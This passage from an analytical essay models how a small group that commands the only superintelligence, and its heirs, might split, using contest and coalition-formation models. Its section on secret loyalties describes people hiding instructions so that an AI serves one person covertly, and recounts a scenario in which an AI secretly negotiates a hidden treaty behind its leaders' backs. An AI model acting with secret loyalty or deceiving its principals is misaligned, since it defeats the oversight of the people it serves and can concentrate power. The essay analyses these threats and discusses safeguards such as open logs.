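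The writer Noah Smith has offered a narrower version of the theory, which Mounk quotes and rejects. Smith suggests that jobs in academia, law and journalism became much scarcer, and that the people who had prepared for them fuelled some of the unrest of the 2010s. This partly answers the complaint that there have always been too many aspiring professors, because Smith identifies when the surplus grew. Advertised history posts roughly matched new doctorates until the 2008 recession, then fell steeply. Mounk replies that the mismatch was about as bad in the 1970s. He allows that Smith's account looks plausible for the leaders of Occupy Wall Street and the activists of 2020, but he considers those movements a sideshow.

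Turchin can also explain the working-class voters, since he has always held that a counter-elite needs popular discontent. But this does not explain the leaders. If the people who overturn a political order are as likely to be successful insiders as failed applicants, counting the applicants will not show where the danger is. Neither Turchin's figures on lawyers nor Smith's version of the theory resolves this problem.

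Turchin and Korotayev explain the shifting meaning of "elite" by saying that each country needs a model suited to its own institutions. That is a good reason to count examination candidates in China and lawyers in America, but not to use several definitions for the same country in the same decade.

### Professionals displaced by AI

In the same 2023 post, Turchin made a prediction that could help settle the argument about graduates. He expected generative AI to give society a severe shock within about a decade by taking work from people with advanced degrees. Machines had previously hurt workers who found it hard to organise, but lawyers and other professionals have the skills and connections to lead a movement. He was most worried about recent law graduates, and cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He warned that societies with many educated people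 and no work for them usually end in revolution or civil war.

A shortage of work for graduates would not by itself confirm this, because AI might not be the main cause. Mounk notes that technology and consulting firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then became more selective, which would also leave young graduates without offers. Not everyone who loses a career rebels, and many may take other work, retrain or withdraw from politics.

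Turchin's prediction differs from ordinary worries about unemployment in its claim that people who lose work to AI will become a counter-elite. This claim would gain support if, by the early 2030s, displaced professionals were much more likely than other educated people to organise radical movements, especially in the occupations and cities that had lost the most work to AI. The comparison needs to be with other educated people because graduates lead most political movements anyway. The claim would fail if millions of professionals lost their prospects and the radical leaders still came mainly from successful careers. It would remain untested if AI created as many good careers as it destroyed.

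General unrest would be much weaker evidence, because too many other things can cause it. In a reply to a reader of the post, Turchin agreed that the number of Americans in the most rebellious age group was already falling. By his formula, that should reduce the pressure somewhat.

### Groups with few seats

Nearly all of this dispute concerns graduates and professionals, who number in the millions and whose ambitions are hard to measure. If ten families held ten seats, everyone would know how many seats there were, and a family tree would show who had a claim to one. Mounk's charge that "elite" has no fixed meaning would therefore have little force in this case. Unlike a disappointed novelist, who can find a job in advertising, most of the heirs who missed out could not find an equivalent position elsewhere.

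Tests of structural-demographic theory provide little evidence about groups of this kind. The Qing study measures competition for a degree that led to a career in government, and the Taiping leaders came from far outside the court. In the forecast for the United States, the elite is inferred from wages. Some of the medieval cases, such as the Wars of the Roses, come closer, since great families were fighting over a crown and the offices that went with it, but researchers chose those cases because there had been a war.

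To test the theory, researchers would need to count the living people with a recognised claim in each of many ruling families, decade by decade, including decades without conflict. They could then see whether conflict became more likely as the number of claimants per position rose, or only when the succession was unclear or the claimants had troops. The Ming clan had tens of thousands of members and very few revolts, which is a reason to doubt that the number of claimants matters most.

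The Qing court's response to the Taiping Rebellion suggests another reason for doubt, which is that a ruling group can delay conflict by giving some of its positions to the people it had shut out. Orlandi and colleagues report that Manchus, the dynasty's own people, held about 36 per cent of the posts of governor-general, the highest in the provinces, before the rebellion and 27 per cent afterwards, while the Han Chinese share rose. Sharing positions is easier for an empire with many provinces than for ten commanders, who would each have to give up their seat or let newcomers dilute their vote.

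## Third dispute: would the heirs to a superintelligence split?

If ten commanders let newcomers in, each commander's vote would count for less, but they would all live just as comfortably. How hard their heirs would fight depends on whether the heirs cared about voting power or comfort, and on what the AI would let them do to each other.

Suppose the ten command the only superintelligence and no outsider can resist it. Each has one vote. The AI carries out any order that more than half of them support, including an order to expel or arrest a colleague. They die at roughly the ages people do now, and each has two children with someone from outside the group. They have not adopted a charter that removes decisions from their control. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others. The assumption that there is only one superintelligence may matter most, although it is the least obvious.

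### What abundance would settle

Access to the system's work is the easiest kind to share. *AI 2027* suggests that an economy run by robots might double in less than a year. If ten founders and their descendants had two heirs each, the number of heirs would double only about once every thirty years. Ten doublings of the economy would multiply output by about a thousand before the founders' children had grown up. Shortages of energy and raw materials would eventually slow this growth, but by then each of the forty grandchildren could be far richer than any founder had been.

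This would end most rivalry over income, medicine and housing. It would also leave little purpose for patronage networks like those Goldstone blames for dividing the English elite, because those networks competed for rewards from a state that could not afford to satisfy everyone.

A say in what the superintelligence is ordered to do is harder to share, because some questions can have only one answer. If one heir wants to cover the Moon with data centres and another wants to leave it untouched, no amount of growth will satisfy both.

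Admitting more commanders also weakens each vote. If everyone else votes at random, a commander in a group of ten decides the outcome about 25 per cent of the time, and one in a group of 160 about 6 per cent. Making the group sixteen times larger therefore reduces each member's influence by only about three-quarters. Real heirs would not vote at random, and if the same six commanders in a group of ten always vote together, the other four never decide anything. Those four could have more influence on a committee of 160 where alliances shift.

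The power to decide who else may command is harder still to share, because there is only one list of authorised commanders. Anthropic exercised a mild version of this power in 2026, when it gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences first. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls this arrangement, Project Glasswing, a useful precedent, but also points out that a few private actors now decide who can have an important technology and who can prepare for it. Unlike the organisations left out of Glasswing, heirs left off the list of commanders could not buy a competing model or complain to a government.

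Abundance would also change what the commanders needed from one another. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on how dictators try to survive, including why they give jobs that require competence to people chosen for loyalty. An obedient superintelligence would be both loyal and competent, so the commanders would not have to choose between the two. But they would also no longer need one another's skills, which are a common reason to tolerate a difficult colleague. Such a colleague would contribute only his vote, and the others might prefer to make decisions without him.

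### Three ways to fill the seats

The founders could give each seat to one heir, admit every descendant, or let the sitting commanders choose their successors. After four generations of heirs, the results would be as follows:

| Rule | Commanders | Living great-great-grandchildren without a seat | Most likely source of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heir per seat | 10 | 150 | Commanders replace a colleague with his relative |
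| All descendants admitted | 160 | 0 | A smaller committee takes the real decisions |
| Sitting commanders choose | 10 | Up to 160 | A majority fills every vacancy with its allies |

If each seat passes to one heir, a sister whose brother inherits can do little on her own. She has no soldiers, the AI ignores her orders, and any followers she gathered would face an army of machines.

She could still be useful to someone who already has a seat. Suppose six commanders want to get rid of her brother. If they abolished his seat, every other family would wonder whether it was next, but if they gave it to her, they could say they had respected the family's rights. Ottoman rebels used the princes in the palace in much this way. Her brother can work this out, so he has a reason to keep her away from his colleagues, or even to harm her. An heir without followers could therefore still frighten a commander,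 as cousins frightened the rulers in Ibn Khaldun's account.

Admitting all descendants leaves nobody out, but it rewards large families. If nine families have two children per heir and the tenth has four, the tenth will have 256 of the 400 commanders in the fourth generation, enough to outvote everyone else. The founders could prevent this by giving each family a tenth of the votes to divide among its members. Each family would then have to settle its own quarrels about how to vote.

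A group of 160 could not discuss every order either. It would probably appoint an executive committee, and if the committee had ten seats, 150 commanders would be outside it. They would still be better off than the 150 who have no seat under the one-heir rule, because they could vote the committee out. They would lose this protection if the committee gained the power to decide who could vote.

When sitting commanders choose their successors, a small majority can become permanent. Suppose the group has split 6–4. Each time one of the four dies, the six choose an ally to replace him. When one of the six dies, the other five still outnumber the four and can choose another ally. Once the original four are dead, the faction holds all ten seats without having expelled anyone. It would lose its majority only if two of its members died before the group could fill either seat, leaving a 4–4 tie.

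The founders' children would have a weaker claim under this rule if the founders had said from the start that no seat could pass to a relative. The most dangerous of the disappointed might then be trusted assistants who had expected an appointment. They would know how the system worked and which commanders disliked each other, but they could do little without a commander's help.

### What a contest for the top seat would cost

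Suppose the heirs decide to have a chairman with the final say, and several of them want the job. Gordon Tullock, the economist who recommended primogeniture, also devised a simple model of such contests. Each of n rivals spends something to win a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. Nobody recovers what he spent. Spending can mean favours, time or personal risk as well as money.

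If one rival spends x and each of the others spends y, his expected gain is

Vx/(x + (n − 1)y) − x

He will keep spending until one more unit costs as much as it adds to his expected prize. Since the rivals are alike, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V |
| 40 | 0.024V | 0.975V |
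| 160 | 0.006V | 0.994V |

In Tullock's model, going from one rival to two creates most of the waste that going from one to ten does, and going from ten to 160 adds only about a tenth to the total. In Turchin's formula, by contrast, sixteen times as many claimants per post means at least sixteen times as much pressure, unless the claimants also become richer. If Tullock's model is closer to the truth, a group that already has ten serious rivals gains little by limiting births and much more by agreeing on a single heir.

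It could also make the prize smaller. V is the difference between winning and losing, so it is enormous if the losers expect to die and much smaller if they expect a long, comfortable life. Halving V would cut the spending of 160 rivals from 0.994 to 0.497 of the original prize, while cutting their number to ten would reduce it only to 0.9. Abundance helps if the losers believe the winner will keep them comfortable. They may find that hard to believe, since the winner would command the system that supports them.

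A more general version of the model includes a number r, which measures how strongly a rival's effort affects their chance of winning. Total spending is rV(n − 1)/n, at least when r is no more than 1. If r is 0.2, ten rivals spend a total of 0.18V, compared with 0.9V when r is 1. If the AI enforced a clear succession rule, r would fall towards zero, because effort would not change who inherited.

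The model leaves out alliances, though, and a group of ten would have many. It also treats the contest as a single event, but a losing heir who expects another in five years may spend that time preparing for it.

### Why a majority might stop at eight

Suppose six of the ten consider expelling the other four. Each would then have a sixth of the votes instead of a tenth. But any four of the six could later expel the remaining two, so each of the six has to ask whether he would be next.

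In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published a model of this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, people want above all to stay in the ruling group, and those who stay prefer it to be small. Anyone the group expels loses all power for good. Nobody can make a binding promise, and everyone can foresee what will happen after each expulsion.

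With exactly equal votes and a strict majority, the stable sizes follow from working upwards:

- A pair is stable because neither member has a majority.
- A group of three is unstable. Any two can expel the third, and as a pair they will be safe.
- A group of four is stable. It takes three to expel one, and the three know that two of them could then expel the last.
- Groups of five, six and seven are unstable, because four members have a majority in each and will be safe afterwards.
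- A group of eight is stable. It takes at least five to expel anyone, and a group of five, six or seven would shrink to four.

The stable sizes are therefore 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Ten commanders would fall to eight, because eight of them can expel the other two and then be safe from further expulsions. The arithmetic doesn't determine which two will go. If the group admitted all 160 great-great-grandchildren, it would fall to 128, and one member in five would again lose a seat.

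If power is slightly unequal, the stable group sizes become 1, 3, 7 and 15, so ten commanders would fall to seven. A pair is unstable because the stronger member has more than half the power and can remove the other. A group of three is stable because no member has a majority alone, and if two removed the third, the weaker of them could be removed next.

Strength can even be a disadvantage. Suppose four commanders have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weakest together have 12 out of 22, a majority, and they are safe with each other because if two of them expelled the third, the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker. The model therefore predicts that they will remove the strongest. With ten nearly equal commanders, it predicts that the seven weakest will expel the three strongest.

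A death can be dangerous simply because it changes the number of votes, even without grief or fading trust. If one of eight commanders with equal votes dies and his seat stays empty, four of the remaining seven can safely expel the other three. A founder who wants to protect his colleagues should therefore have a successor ready to take over the same day.

Requiring more than a simple majority may not help. If expulsion needs more than two-thirds of the votes, a group of ten commanders still shrinks to eight. A group of four, which was safe under majority rule, no longer is, because three members can expel the fourth without fearing that two of them will then expel the third. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also find that a higher threshold does not always produce a larger ruling group.

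A unanimity rule protects all ten if the person the others want to expel also has a vote, since he can refuse. If only the others must agree, the group shrinks from ten to nine. The nine stop there because expelling another would leave eight, and seven of those could then expel the eighth.

More surprisingly, an AI that enforces promises can either protect shared rule or weaken it, depending on whether the whole group or a faction signs first. If all ten commanders agree that the AI must never carry out an expulsion, and nobody can change this without every member's consent, the group stays at ten. If instead a majority can have the AI enforce any promise its members make to each other, six commanders can guarantee one another's seats for life and expel the other four. Without the guarantee, the six would have been afraid to expel so many, and only that fear protected the minority. The group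 ends with six members instead of eight.

The exact sizes deserve little confidence because they depend on everybody knowing the rules, counting votes correctly and expecting everyone else to do the same. Bolshevik leaders were often much less careful. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin against Trotsky, and Stalin later had both of them shot. Bukharin helped Stalin against Zinoviev and Kamenev and was executed two years after them. If heirs are this short-sighted, their group will not stop shrinking at eight.

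### Whether a faction could leave

An heir whom the others outvote might prefer to leave and take a share of the machines. Lawson and Oak (2018), in *Inequality, unrest and the failure of states*, model when factions break away like this. In their model, every faction produces the same amount. Factions that accept the state's authority pool their output and divide it according to their political power. A faction that rebels keeps its own output, minus what it loses in the conflict.

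With ten factions, each produces 10 per cent of the total output. If the penalty for rebelling is 2 per cent of the total, a rebel keeps 8 per cent, so a faction rebels when its share of the pool falls below 8 per cent. Suppose the weakest faction has 7 per cent of the power and leaves. The other nine now have 90 per cent of the original output to divide, but they hold 93 per cent of the original power. A faction with 8.1 per cent of the power, whose share was just enough to keep it from rebelling, now receives about 7.8 per cent of the original output. It leaves too, which makes the next weakest faction worse off, and so on.

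Factions that receive more also gain more power, so inequality grows for as long as the state is at peace. A few isolated rebellions do little harm at first, but later many factions are close to leaving at the same time, and one small rebellion can bring down the state. Lawson and Oak conclude that a state is least stable when its leaders are strongest. Rebellion then makes power more equal, the factions find it worth cooperating again, and the cycle restarts.

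The pattern held under most of the changes Lawson and Oak made to the model, including uneven resources and modest random errors. They did not test it against systematic data, and their historical cases, from Akhenaten's Egypt to the Mongol empire, show only that the idea is plausible. They also left out the possibility that a strong leader might crush the rebels early or limit his own share so that nobody wants to rebel.

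The model's important assumption for the heirs is that rebels keep what they produce. A duke who left a medieval kingdom still had his fields and knights, but an heir who left the only superintelligence would have nothing, so even 1 per cent of the pool would be better than leaving. In the model, nobody would then rebel. But rebellion also made power more equal again. Without it, the strongest commander's advantage would keep growing, which suggests that one person would capture power.

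If instead each family ran its own copy of the system on its own machines, leaving would be a realistic choice again. The families would be much harder to capture, but also much better equipped for a civil war. The founders would have to decide which danger worried them more, probably early, because a commander who already controlled most of the machines would be unlikely to give them up.

The number of systems may depend on how the technology develops. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team behind *AI 2027* now wants several companies in several countries to work slowly towards superintelligence under an international agreement. No single group would then hold supreme power, but a losing faction within one group of commanders could appeal to another group, as discontented princes once appealed to foreign kings.

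The disputes among OpenAI's founders show how much a split depends on whether members can leave and start again elsewhere. They announced the organisation in December 2015, and by 2017 they were arguing about who would control it. Elon Musk left the board in 2018 and sued OpenAI in 2024. In November 2023 the board, which included another founder, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. After leaving OpenAI, Musk and Sutskever each founded another AI company.

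No new generation had taken over, so neither forgotten hardship nor a growing number of children can explain these quarrels. The founders had not risked their lives for one another, so they are a poor test of how long that sort of bond lasts. The way their disputes ended is a more useful comparison. The employees' threat to quit brought Altman back because the company needed them, and the founders who left could hire people and buy chips elsewhere. Heirs who shared the only superintelligence would have no staff who could get an ousted heir reinstated, and an heir who left could not start a rival company.

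Lawson and Oak also consider factions that think ahead. In their example, two factions could take turns leading, much as political parties do in a democracy, or one could cooperate only when it was in charge. If both insist on leading, both do badly. Lawson and Oak call this a form of prisoner's dilemma, but their payoffs make it a game of chicken, because a faction facing an aggressive rival does better by giving way than by fighting. If the heirs faced a prisoner's dilemma, they would fight. In a game of chicken, an heir who could convince the others that he would never back down might get his way without a fight.

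### Secret loyalties and open logs

So far we have assumed that the AI obeys only valid orders from a majority. A commander who could use it privately would not need a majority. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examined how a small group might use AI to seize power. Two of their main concerns were exclusive access, where a few people can use capabilities that nobody else has, and secret loyalty, where a system seems to serve everyone but really serves one person.

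The committee in *AI 2027* faces both dangers. Some members consider hiding instructions in the document that sets the AI's goals, so that the AI would serve them while pretending to obey the company and the government. They hold back partly because their allies might lose their nerve and expose them, or the AI might betray them. Another obstacle is that the researchers can read the AI's reasoning, so a secret loyalty would be hard to hide.

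*AI 2027* observes that if the AI's instructions put one executive at the top of the chain of command, he could order it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him, and that this would probably be legal. Every replacement of the system would create the same opportunity, and a conspirator would have to succeed only once among the many replacements that could occur over four generations of heirs.

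The committee's main safeguard is its open logs, which members, their staff and their AI assistants can all read. This should work better among heirs than most rules do, because each heir would have a personal interest in reading the others' records. It would fail if the heirs grew bored of reading the records, or if they used the same compromised AI to read them.

Some other restraints on the committee would not exist for the heirs. When the committee decides to help both political parties equally, some members act on principle, but others fear that a colleague would otherwise tell the public. The committee also expects Congress and the courts to object if it chooses the winner of the election. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the scenario's two endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the second case, an heir who discovered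 a colleague's plot would have no court or voters to tell, only the other commanders, some of whom might be part of the plot.

Heirs might also copy the scenario's treaty enforcer. The American and Chinese AIs do not trust each other, so they design a third AI whose highest priority is to uphold their treaty, and chips that can run nothing else. Once most of the machines on both sides use these chips, anyone who wants to attack the other country must first win a civil war at home. The ten families could protect their seats in the same way. In the story, however, the Chinese AI has negotiated a different treaty behind the public one without its leaders' knowledge. Ten commanders who asked an AI to draft such an agreement would need to be very sure that the AI obeyed all of them.

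### Would safety make the heirs kinder?

Some people expect unlimited power to improve a ruler. They argue that most cruel rulers acted out of fear, greed or ignorance. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family, and his advisers told him whatever he wanted to hear. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have nothing to fear, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could ask a superintelligence for the truth. After a few decades, an ordinary person in that position might become more generous than he began. A small cooperative group might be safer still, because its kinder members could restrain a cruel one.

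Others expect the opposite, because people with more power over others have usually treated them worse. Leopold II was a tolerable king to the Belgians while he treated the Congolese, over whom he had more power, monstrously. A ruler who could have any adviser he liked might choose one that flattered him, and nobody could make him listen to criticism. If there were several such rulers, the one who spent the least on ordinary people might defeat the others.

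Both arguments are mainly about how the rulers would treat everyone else. They apply to splits among the commanders only if the commanders are safe from each other, which they are not under majority rule. A commander whom any six colleagues can expel is in much the same position as a king who fears being overthrown, even if robots protect him from everyone outside the group. The hopeful argument is therefore strongest for a single ruler, or for a group whose members cannot remove one another. If members can remove one another, fear may shape the heirs' characters long before generosity does.

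Even heirs who all wanted to do good could split over what that required, such as whether to let people create billions of new minds or whether to leave the stars untouched.

### Civil war, shared rule or one ruler

A civil war among the heirs is plausible if each faction controls its own machines, or if there is another superintelligence the losers can appeal to. Otherwise, factions would probably fight through votes and appointments, but they could still do lasting damage. If two founders died together and the remaining eight split 4–4 over who should replace them, nobody could give the AI a valid new order. It would presumably keep following its old orders, and the two sides could spend years blocking each other.

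Shared rule could last if the founders took a few precautions while they still trusted one another. They would have the AI refuse to expel anyone without that person's consent, name a successor for every seat in advance, and guarantee a good life to relatives who did not get a seat. The founders would give up little money or comfort, but each would lose the chance to rule alone, and one who expected to win might refuse. A serious objection is that the rule against expulsion would also protect a commander who turned out to be dangerous. A group of ten might instead let the other nine suspend that commander's vote for a limited time, but then any nine could silence the tenth whenever they liked.

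One-person rule becomes more likely if someone can use the AI privately. If the AI were secretly loyal to one member of the group, he could seize power in a single gamble instead of the series that Svolik describes, and his colleagues might learn of it only after he had won. Even without a plot, a determined commander could keep taking a little more than his share, since his colleagues would have nowhere else to go and he would no longer need their skills.

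If there is one superintelligence and a bare majority can give it any order, the group seems more likely to shrink than to fight a civil war. It might stop at eight or seven if its members were as far-sighted as Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume, but it might shrink further, as the Bolshevik leadership did. The shrinking could begin among the founders, since it requires only a majority that wants more power and an AI that will carry out the order. Heirs would trust each other less than the founders did, and their arrival would give a majority relatives to put in a colleague's place.
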